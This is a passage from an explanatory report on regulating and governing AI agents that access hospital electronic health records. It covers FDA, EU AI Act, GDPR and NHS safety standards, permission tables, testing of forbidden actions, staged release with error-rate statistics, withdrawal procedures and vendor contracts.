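ONC had also wanted to state explicitly that "access" and "use" include access and use by autonomous AI. It didn't adopt that wording, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026), but the existing rules still apply when the technology is automated. Another proposal, HTI-6, could appear by the end of 2026.

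### Advice, action and the FDA

Software that helps to diagnose or treat patients can count as a medical device, which brings it under the FDA. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act excludes some decision-support software if it meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, for example from the patient's record.
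3. It supports or gives recommendations to a healthcare professional.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

The discharge assistant arguably meets all four conditions when it proposes the potassium test. The doctor receives a recommendation, and the screen can show the new diuretic and the last potassium result behind it. The FDA's January 2026 guidance also helps, because the agency doesn't intend to enforce device requirements against software just for offering a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

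In the potassium protocol described earlier, by contrast, the software orders the drug before a doctor has seen the case. No professional receives a recommendation to review, so the software meets neither the third condition nor the fourth. A developer can turn software outside the FDA's remit into a likely device by removing one approval step, even if the model and its medical reasoning stay the same.

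Software that fails one of these conditions is a device only if it also meets the general definition of one, which an agent that books appointments usually won't. The guidance isn't binding, although the statute is. The FDA can also choose not to enforce its rules, as it signalled for prescription renewals in Utah.

Tools that only write notes can reach the market without any federal review. HealthDay quotes Raj Ratwani, a safety researcher at MedStar Health, as saying there was "currently no safeguard in place" to vet AI scribes at the federal level. A hospital therefore can't assume that a regulator has tested a scribe just because it is on the market.

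### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. An AI tool in a hospital can qualify as high-risk in two ways. It can have a use listed in Annex III, such as emergency patient triage, or it can be a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an assessment by an outside body. After a change to the law in July 2026, the duties start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

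A tool that ranks patients in an emergency department is therefore explicitly listed as high-risk. The discharge assistant isn't listed, so whether it is high-risk depends on device law. If it only summarised the chart, it might not be a device. But it also proposes a potassium test, which makes high-risk status more likely, because EU device rules generally put software that informs treatment decisions in a class that needs outside assessment.

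The act divides duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, the article lists the minimum contents of a log. It gives no such list for hospital tools, so a provider has to work out whether to record refused requests or the version of the model.

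Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article also mentions automation bias but doesn't require a person to approve each action in advance, so a system that orders potassium under a protocol could comply if staff could monitor it, stop it and cancel its orders in time.

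Under Article 26, the hospital as deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Naming a busy ward doctor in a policy is unlikely to be enough. The hospital must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. That minimum is short for clinical work, because the hospital might already have deleted the logs by the time an annual check-up revealed the assistant's mistake.

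Under Article 25, a hospital also takes on the provider's duties, even unintentionally, if it changes an AI system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. This could happen if a hospital bought a general assistant to summarise messages and then used it to rank emergency patients.

### European rules on records and personal data

The European Health Data Space regulation will require EHR systems on the EU market to have a standard logging component. For each access or group of accesses, the component must record the healthcare provider and the specific individual who gained access, the categories of data, the time and the data's origin. The main duties start in March 2029 for systems that handle patient summaries and prescriptions, and in March 2031 for those that handle laboratory results and discharge reports.

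These fields would show that the doctor's account opened a laboratory result, but they might not show that the assistant read it. The regulation's minimum list doesn't include a field for the software, though a manufacturer could add one and hospitals would be wise to ask for it.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, and its Article 25 requires the hospital to build data protection into its systems and, by default, to process only the personal data that each purpose needs. This covers how much data the hospital collects, what it does with them, how long it keeps them and who can access them. If a vendor's standard setup lets the discharge assistant read the whole record, the hospital should narrow that access before launch instead of leaving each doctor to do so.

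Regulators have acted on badly managed permissions. In 2018, Portugal's data protection authority fined a hospital near Lisbon €400,000. The hospital had 985 active accounts with a doctor's level of access but only 296 doctors. A hospital could end up with the same problem if it creates a service account for each AI tool it pilots and never removes the old accounts.

In *I v. Finland* (2008), a nurse with HIV suspected that colleagues at the hospital where she worked had read her patient record. The system's log showed only the five most recent consultations, and it identified the department instead of the person. She couldn't prove who had looked, so her claim failed in the Finnish courts. The European Court of Human Rights ruled that Finland had violated her right to private life because the hospital hadn't adequately protected her record against unauthorised access. A patient today could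 face much the same difficulty if an AI tool's log names only a shared account.

Article 22 of the GDPR also gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions for health data are narrow and include explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. An AI tool that sent patients away from an emergency department without any human involvement could well fall under this article.

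A decision may still count as automated if a human reviews it but always agrees. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score produced by a company was itself an automated decision when lenders relied on it heavily. A triage score that nurses almost never change might count too, though a court could decide otherwise because triage differs from credit.

### Clinical safety standards in England

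England has two mandatory standards for health IT under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that deploys the product. Each organisation must appoint a registered clinician as clinical safety officer, keep a hazard log (a list of ways the system could harm patients) and write a safety case (an evidence-based argument that the remaining risks are acceptable).

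Neither standard prescribes scopes or forbids a particular permission. For the discharge assistant, one hazard might be a potassium test ordered for the wrong patient. The manufacturer could list the connector's check of patient identifiers as a control and attach the results from testing that check. If it cites a sentence in the prompt instead, the safety officer should ask how often the model ignores that sentence. The format makes weak controls easier to spot if the officer knows enough about language models to ask such questions.

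The two standards also cover changes after launch. If the manufacturer replaces the model or gives the assistant permission to create referrals, both it and the hospital need to reassess the hazards. A hospital that receives model updates automatically may not know when to reassess, so it needs a contract that requires the manufacturer to notify it.

In its April 2025 guidance on AI scribes, NHS England expects organisations to meet both DCB0129 and DCB0160, assess the effects on data protection and have clinicians check the output. It also warns that a scribe that generates summaries may count as a medical device. Such guidance has less force than the two standards. But the standards cover health IT generally, so an agent that writes notes or prepares orders needs a safety case even if no guidance covers it.

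### Must an AI tool have its own identity, and may it sign?

None of these rules clearly requires an AI tool to have its own identity in the EHR. HIPAA's identification requirement applies to users, and the European Health Data Space's applies to individuals. The AI Act requires a high-risk system to log its own events, but the vendor may hold those logs, and they may have no identifier in common with the EHR's logs. HHS's stalled proposal comes closest to requiring a separate identity. A hospital can still argue from the existing rules that it needs separate identities, because it can hardly "examine" a tool's activity, as HIPAA requires, if it can't tell that activity from the doctor's.

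None of them contains a general ban on an AI tool signing an order either. The AI Act requires oversight, but this can take place after the order is signed. Under the FDA's rules, a tool that acts alone is more likely to need the agency's review, and a device that passes review may be allowed to act. Article 22 of the GDPR could stop some decisions made without human involvement, but it is doubtful whether it covers a routine blood test, which may not affect the patient significantly enough.

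The firmer limits come from rules about who may practise medicine and prescribe. American rules on hospital orders and controlled drugs require a practitioner's authentication, and state laws decide who can be a practitioner. Legislators wrote those laws to keep unqualified people from prescribing, and they can make exceptions for software. Utah made an exception for prescription renewals by agreeing not to enforce its rules against one company. A similar waiver could remove the legal protection a hospital relies on to keep its assistant from signing. An EHR set to reject the assistant's signature would still do so until someone at the hospital changed the setting.

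## How a hospital grants, tests and withdraws permissions

An administrator can change, in a few minutes, the setting that stops the assistant from signing, possibly without anyone on the ward noticing. A hospital therefore needs a procedure that specifies who may widen a permission, what evidence they need and how to withdraw the permission.

| Step | What staff do for the discharge assistant | Reason to go no further |
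|---|---|---|
| Inventory | List the assistant, its vendor, its version and every credential it holds | Nobody can name all its credentials |
| Owners | A senior ward doctor and an EHR engineer accept responsibility by name | Nobody accepts |
| Hazard analysis | List the ways it could harm a patient, with a control for each | A serious hazard has only the prompt as its control |
| Permission table | Write down what it may read, draft, propose and execute | A permission has no task that needs it |
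| Testing | Attempt every forbidden action | Any attempt succeeds |
| Staged release | Start on one ward, with a doctor checking everything | A serious error, or too few cases to judge |
| Monitoring | Review logs, corrections and complaints | Doctors have stopped correcting anything |
| Removal | Disable the credentials and correct what the tool wrote | An old credential still works |

### Finding the tools already in use

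A hospital can't limit a tool it doesn't know about. For the Imprivata survey mentioned earlier, the research firm Vanson Bourne polled 250 American healthcare leaders responsible for identity security or AI strategy. TechTarget's *Shadow AI prevalent, as 72% of health orgs deploy without IT approval* reports that 28% said their organisation already had AI agents in production, and another 44% were testing them. AI tools or agents went into use without formal IT approval, at least occasionally, at 72% of the organisations. Staff at 37% set up agents' identities and permissions in an ad hoc or unapproved way.

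The 72% is the share of leaders who reported unapproved deployments, not the share of tools that lacked approval, and many of those tools may have no connection to an EHR. The survey's sponsor, Imprivata (2026), sells access-control products, including one for AI agents that it launched in March, so it benefits when hospitals worry about unapproved AI tools. *Most health systems deploy AI tools without formal IT approval* (Gliadkovskaya, 2026) reports the finding most convenient for the sponsor, that only 17% of the executives thought existing ways of managing identity were sufficient without changes.

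One health system had roughly three times as many agents as use cases that had passed formal review, according to a count reported by the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI, 2026), whose members include health systems and AI developers. Staff had built these agents with approved "low-code" tools, which require little programming.

A hospital can start its inventory of AI tools with the EHR's list of registered applications and the scopes each one holds. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a book chapter for academic medical centres, recommends also recording how much each tool does without a person's approval. Purchasing records help too, because vendors add AI features to products that hospitals already own.

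None of these lists would have included the Otter assistant that joined the doctors' meeting in Ontario. According to *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026), it joined through the personal calendar of a physician who had left the hospital fifteen months earlier. So the hospital also has to ask staff what they use, and they will answer more honestly if admitting to an unapproved tool leads to a review rather than a reprimand.

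### Owners and hazards

The clinical owner decides what the task requires and which mistakes are serious. The technical owner configures the access and can switch it off. Each needs a deputy for nights and holidays, and if an owner leaves without a successor, the tool's permissions should expire. A senior appointment, such as a chief AI officer, does not replace these owners. In the Imprivata survey, about 73% of leaders whose organisations had a chief AI officer still said that agents could go into use without IT approval.

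For the hazard analysis, CHAI suggests asking clinicians how they would supervise a staff member doing the same task, and then what the assistant might get wrong that a person almost certainly wouldn't. A trainee who couldn't open the allergy list would tell someone, but the assistant might carry on and write the summary without it. Inaction can also be a hazard. If the assistant usually proposes a potassium test and one day doesn't, the doctor may assume that the patient doesn't need one.

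The analysis may also show that part of the task doesn't need an agent. For example, the connector can copy the latest potassium result into the summary without one. CHAI's guide warns that unnecessary autonomy only adds cost and clutter.

### The permission table

*Why Hospitals Need Authority Maps for AI Agents* (Tsipursky, 2026) argues that access lists aren't enough, because a hospital may know that an agent can open a record without knowing whether it may message the patient or trigger an order. In its audit protocol, the US health department asks organisations to define access levels such as read-only, modify and full access. "Modify" could cover both correcting a draft and stopping an anticoagulant, so the hospital needs to define permissions in more detail.

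| Level | Discharge assistant | Control that enforces it | Attempt that should fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | The open chart: allergies, diagnoses, prescriptions, existing orders, notes and the past year's laboratory results | The token covers one patient and the listed resource types, and the connector sets the dates | Open a second patient's chart |
| Draft | One new discharge summary, marked as preliminary | The token allows creating documents but not updating them, and the connector sets the status | Save a final summary, or change an old note |
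| Propose | Unsigned orders for blood tests on a short list | The connector checks the list and counts the orders, and the EHR accepts only drafts from this application | Order an MRI scan, or send an active order |
| Execute | Nothing | The connector offers no function that takes effect without a person | Send the summary to an outside practice |
| Forbidden | Signing, prescribing, deleting, and using break-the-glass access | The EHR rejects all four from this application, and the token has no delete permission | Sign the potassium test |

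If the control column lists only a sentence from the prompt, the hospital should treat the action as permitted. The "execute" row is empty because a doctor approves everything the assistant produces. The potassium protocol has a separate account, so it would need its own table.

The table should also give each permission an expiry date, perhaps six months away. If the owners don't renew a permission by then, it lapses. Renewing permissions is a little inconvenient, but without an expiry date a forgotten pilot project can keep its access for years.

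### Three ways to rank a permission

Hospitals can't scrutinize every permission equally. They can rank permissions by how sensitive the data are, how much the tool does without approval, or how easily staff can reverse the tool's actions, but these rankings often differ.

| Permission | Data sensitivity | Autonomy | Can staff reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read psychotherapy notes for a summary that a doctor checks | High | Low | Nothing changes in the record, but nobody can recall a leak |
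| Prepare an unsigned potassium test | Moderate | Low | Yes, by deleting the draft |
| Cancel clinic appointments without approval | Low | High | Yes at first, but not once the date has passed |
| Send a summary to an outside practice after a doctor approves it | High | Low | No |

If a hospital ranks permissions by the sensitivity of the data, reading psychotherapy notes needs much more scrutiny than cancelling appointments, because an appointment contains little more than a name, a clinic and a time. But a patient who has just started a diuretic could be seriously harmed if a tool cancels the appointment at which a doctor would have checked their potassium, even though no private information leaves the hospital. If the hospital ranks permissions by autonomy or reversibility instead, cancelling appointments needs more scrutiny than reading the notes.

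Hughes (2026) argues for reversibility in *Healthcare AI Governance*. Hospitals have decades of practice at deciding who may see what, but Hughes worries more about what an agent could break and how far the damage could spread before a person saw it. On this view, a credential that can only read the live EHR is less dangerous than one that can write to it.

Read-only access is often less risky than write access, but the harm it causes can be permanent. A hospital can correct a wrong allergy entry, but it can't take back an HIV result leaked by a read-only tool. A tool's degree of autonomy is also an unreliable guide to its risk. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* points out that an agent submitting requests to insurers can cause substantial harm even though the work is administrative, because its error reaches another organisation's system before anyone checks it. The chapter treats the delay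 between an action and its discovery as the most important factor.

It makes more sense for a hospital to use each of the three rankings for a different decision than to take the strictest of the three for each permission, which would class nearly everything as high risk. Sensitivity can determine what the tool may read, reversibility whether a person must approve an action first, and autonomy how often staff review what the tool has done. The cancellation would then need approval even though its data are not very sensitive.

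### Testing the limits

Testing the assistant's limits is easier than testing its work, because the only correct result of a forbidden request is refusal. An agent that plans its own steps may have several good ways to do a task, so CHAI's *Agentic AI* recommends comparing its planned steps with expert review or a set of acceptable plans.

The technical owner should test every type of request the assistant is forbidden to make, using the assistant's real credentials and a fictional patient. Testing with an administrator's credentials wouldn't reveal what the assistant can do. It's also better to send the requests directly than to ask the model to make them, because the model may decline and leave the access control untested.

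Each layer needs its own test because an MRI order blocked by the connector never reaches the EHR, so a broken EHR setting could go unnoticed for months. The owner should send the same request straight to the FHIR interface with the assistant's token. The connector's list of permitted medical tests won't apply there, so the EHR may accept a draft MRI order unless it has a similar list. If the EHR accepts the order, only the connector enforces this limit.

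An error message doesn't prove that nothing happened, so the owner should open the fictional patient's record to confirm that it hasn't changed, and look for the refusal in the log. The owner should also check that permitted requests succeed, because a crashed connector would block forbidden requests too.

Epic's public test system isn't suitable for testing a hospital's permissions, because Epic's terms prohibit security testing there and the system doesn't have the hospital's own settings. The hospital can run the riskier tests, such as deletion, in its own copy of the EHR. It then has to repeat them on a fictional patient in the live system, because the settings there may differ.

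A script can run the whole set of tests in minutes, so the hospital should repeat them after every update to the model, the connector or the EHR. An EHR update may add a resource type that an old scope with an asterisk covers. A new model can't weaken a control outside it, but the vendor may deliver it with new functions or request more scopes. Some tools may also change without a formal update, so testing them nightly is safer. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* (Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn, 2026) describes agents that adjust their behaviour in response to clinicians' corrections and patients' outcomes.

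These tests cover only the forbidden actions that somebody thought of, so the connector should refuse any request that isn't on its permitted list.

### How many supervised cases are enough?

The assistant can make mistakes even when it stays within its limits. The usual way to find out how often this happens is to widen its permissions in stages. Cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote joint guidance on agents, CyberScoop reports. In a passage quoted by ASIS International, they tell organisations to start with clearly defined, low-risk tasks.

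The discharge assistant could begin by drafting summaries that only the project team sees. Doctors on one ward could then see the drafts, first in the assistant's own window and later in the chart. In the last stage, the assistant could prepare unsigned orders. At each stage, a clinician would check every case, and the hospital would count serious errors.

If a tool made a serious error in 1% of cases, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent cases would be

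0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, or about 5%.

By the 3/*n* rule used earlier, after 300 cases without a serious error, the hospital can be 95% confident that the serious error rate is below about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without one, and more if any occur.

| Serious errors seen | Upper bound after 300 cases | Cases needed for a bound of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | About 3,000 |
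| 1 | 1.6% | About 4,740 |
| 2 | 2.1% | About 6,300 |
| 3 | 2.6% | About 7,750 |

A ward that discharges 20 patients a day would reach 300 cases in 15 days and 3,000 in 150. The hospital still has to decide which bound it needs. At 200 discharges a day, a 1% rate of serious errors would mean two a day. That may be tolerable for drafts that doctors check carefully, but not for orders that take effect automatically.

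The bound also assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only half, finding none in 300 cases supports a bound of 2%, not 1%. The hospital should define a serious error before testing starts and judge the assistant's original output, not the doctor's corrected version.

An assistant that makes no errors in testing may still do poorly with unusual patients. If only six of the 300 patients were newborns, the error rate among newborns could still be as high as 39%, since an assistant with that rate would have about a 5% chance (0.61⁶) of making no errors on all six. The hospital could approve the assistant for adults and leave newborns out until it has more evidence. Testing on ordinary cases, however many, would not show how the assistant responds to an attack.

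The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) compares authorising an agent to taking on a new employee, whose responsibilities grow as trust does. The comparison doesn't hold when a vendor replaces the model, because the hospital's trust was based on the old one, so the count towards wider permissions should start again. Running the new version on a few hundred past discharges is a quick first check, though it won't show how doctors react to the new drafts.

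After release, staff can check the assistant less often. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published by IMDA, accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent becomes impractical at scale. But *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* warns that if doctors almost never change or reject the assistant's proposals, they may have stopped reviewing them. Staff should also get an alert whenever somebody changes the assistant's permissions. The joint guidance recommends logging such changes, according to TechInformed.

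### Withdrawing a permission

Withdrawing a permission should be much easier than granting it. Any nurse or doctor should be able to ask for a pause, and one on-call engineer should be able to carry it out without waiting for a committee. Restarting the tool should require approval from both owners.

To withdraw the discharge assistant completely, staff would work through these steps:

1. **Stop new access.** The engineer disables the assistant's registration, and the authorization server issues no more tokens.
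2. **End current access.** The engineer revokes existing tokens and blocks the assistant at the connector. The block matters because some FHIR servers accept a revoked token until it expires.
3. **Close other routes.** Staff remove any service-account keys, database accounts, credentials for older HL7 messages, mailboxes and calendar invitations.
4. **Check that it worked.** The engineer repeats the tests of permitted actions, which should now all fail.
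5. **Deal with unfinished work.** Doctors review the assistant's unsigned orders and drafts before anyone signs them by habit.
6. **Correct the record.** Staff find what the tool wrote, fix the errors and contact anyone who received a copy.

Routing AI tools through a central connection makes it easier to cut off their access. Stanford's ChatEHR platform sends all its language-model traffic through one gateway that handles authorization, logging and monitoring, according to Stanford HAI. A hospital with this design still needs a separate switch for each tool. Otherwise, staff may hesitate to stop a faulty tool because they would lose all the others.

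Recovery is harder if an agent has exposed an administrator's credentials, because whoever has them may have created new accounts. TechTarget's *Healthcare embraces AI while facing an identity security gap* reports a survey by the security company Semperis in which only 27% of healthcare respondents were confident that they could fully recover from such an exposure. Semperis has an interest in this result, but the difficulty of recovery is a good reason never to give an agent an administrator's credentials.

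Correcting the record usually takes the longest. In the earlier example of a model that confuses left and right for a week, a hospital with 200 discharges a day would have 1,400 summaries to check. At five minutes each, checking them would take about 117 hours. Staff should start with patients whom the mistake could soon harm, such as those awaiting surgery.

While the assistant is off, doctors have to write summaries themselves. They probably remember how, but they may have come to rely on it to suggest blood tests. The shutdown message should therefore say what the assistant is no longer doing: "The assistant is off. Nobody is checking whether patients on new diuretics have a potassium test booked."

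*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* recommends deciding in advance who can pause a tool, what triggers an automatic pause, how staff will work without the tool and how often they will test the off switch. It also suggests a rehearsal, which may reveal, for example, that the fallback depends on someone who doesn't work at weekends. The hospital could also switch the tool off for one ordinary day every few months.

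### What contracts cover

Epic's terms for outside developers, last updated in October 2025, cover more than the privacy and security failures mentioned earlier. As between the developer and Epic, the developer is also solely responsible for claims of patient harm and for misconduct such as inappropriately prescribing narcotics. The developer must defend Epic against such claims and cover the cost. These terms protect Epic but don't settle what the developer owes the hospital. A developer's promise to pay is also worth little if it is a start-up with no money or insurance.

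The hospital needs its own contract with the developer. For the discharge assistant, the contract could list the exact scopes, require notice before any change to the model or its functions, and give the hospital the logs. It could also require the developer to help find and correct bad entries, and to delete patient data when the contract ends.

*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* notes that many commercial tools request broad EHR access because it simplifies setup, and advises hospitals to ask for the minimum access the product needs. The best time to negotiate this is before installation, when the vendor has more reason to do the extra setup work because the hospital can still refuse to buy.

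### What professional guidance says about permissions

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and CHAI published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* in 2025. The guidance asks hospitals to appoint someone with technical expertise to lead their use of AI, apply the minimum-necessary standard, audit access logs and reserve the right to audit vendors. It recommends checking tools that inform or drive clinical decisions more often than administrative tools. Its advice on access controls is to limit sensitive data to "authorized personnel", so a hospital still has to decide which actions a tool may take.

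The Joint Commission and CHAI guidance is voluntary, according to *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* by Yoo, Ratican and colleagues. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* reports that the Joint Commission added a voluntary certification in 2026, which covers a hospital's governance but doesn't validate individual products. A certified hospital could therefore still give a tool too much access.

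CHAI's July 2026 guide to agents is more specific about writing. It calls for an authenticated person to attest to an agent's output before it is committed to the EHR, and for clear marking of anything the agent added or changed. Signing the discharge summary would satisfy the attestation rule. It is less clear whether saving an unsigned draft in the chart counts as committing it. Taken literally, the rule would also prevent a potassium protocol from creating orders by itself.

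*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* sets permissions for each type of action. An agent may read the EHR with a limited token and no human approval, but placing an order or changing the medication list requires human approval each time, as well as detailed logs and a kill switch. These rules are close to those in the discharge assistant's table, but the chapter allows summary-level logs for reading, which wouldn't be enough to reconstruct what the assistant had seen before it proposed a date.

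The Health Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body that advises on cybersecurity, approaches permissions through security and purchasing in its *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026). The guide starts with justifying a use case, then moves to vendor evaluation, contract negotiation and implementation. A hospital that follows this order can settle the assistant's permissions before anyone installs it. The guide also helps organisations find AI in technology they already have, according to the American Hospital Association (2026).

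The council followed this in June with a guide to AI governance that covers agents. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Sector Publishes A.I. Cybersecurity Governance Framework* (2026) explains that the guide addresses clinical safety only where it overlaps with cybersecurity, and that organisations need a broader programme for the rest. The guide therefore covers a stolen token, but probably not a badly chosen date for a blood test.

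### Small hospitals

A rural hospital with two IT staff can't build its own connector or employ a separate technical owner for each tool, so it will often use the vendor's default permissions. Bettelheim reports that such hospitals may need AI the most because their budgets are tight and their staff are overworked, but could be especially vulnerable.

Some of this work takes little time or staff. The hospital can ask the vendor for a list of the assistant's permission scopes and turn off its write access until someone has tested it. One person can try ten forbidden actions on a fictional patient in an afternoon. It is also important to know whether the vendor can explain how to block the assistant from signing orders, and the hospital can find that out with a phone call.

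Neighbouring hospitals could share a technical owner and a set of tests. They could also share results, since a hospital with five discharges a day would need 600 days to reach 3,000 cases alone. Pooled cases are useful evidence about the model if every hospital runs the same version on similar patients. But each hospital has to test its own limits, because one wrong setting in its EHR can undo a control that works at the other hospitals.

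CHAI offers free guidance to organisations of every size, including small community health centres, according to its *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026). The Joint Commission and CHAI accept that the vendor may do some of the monitoring, provided that the hospital agrees on this when it buys the product. This is sensible, but the vendor would then be reporting on its own product. A small hospital should at least keep the ability to switch the tool off without the vendor, and know who will do it overnight.
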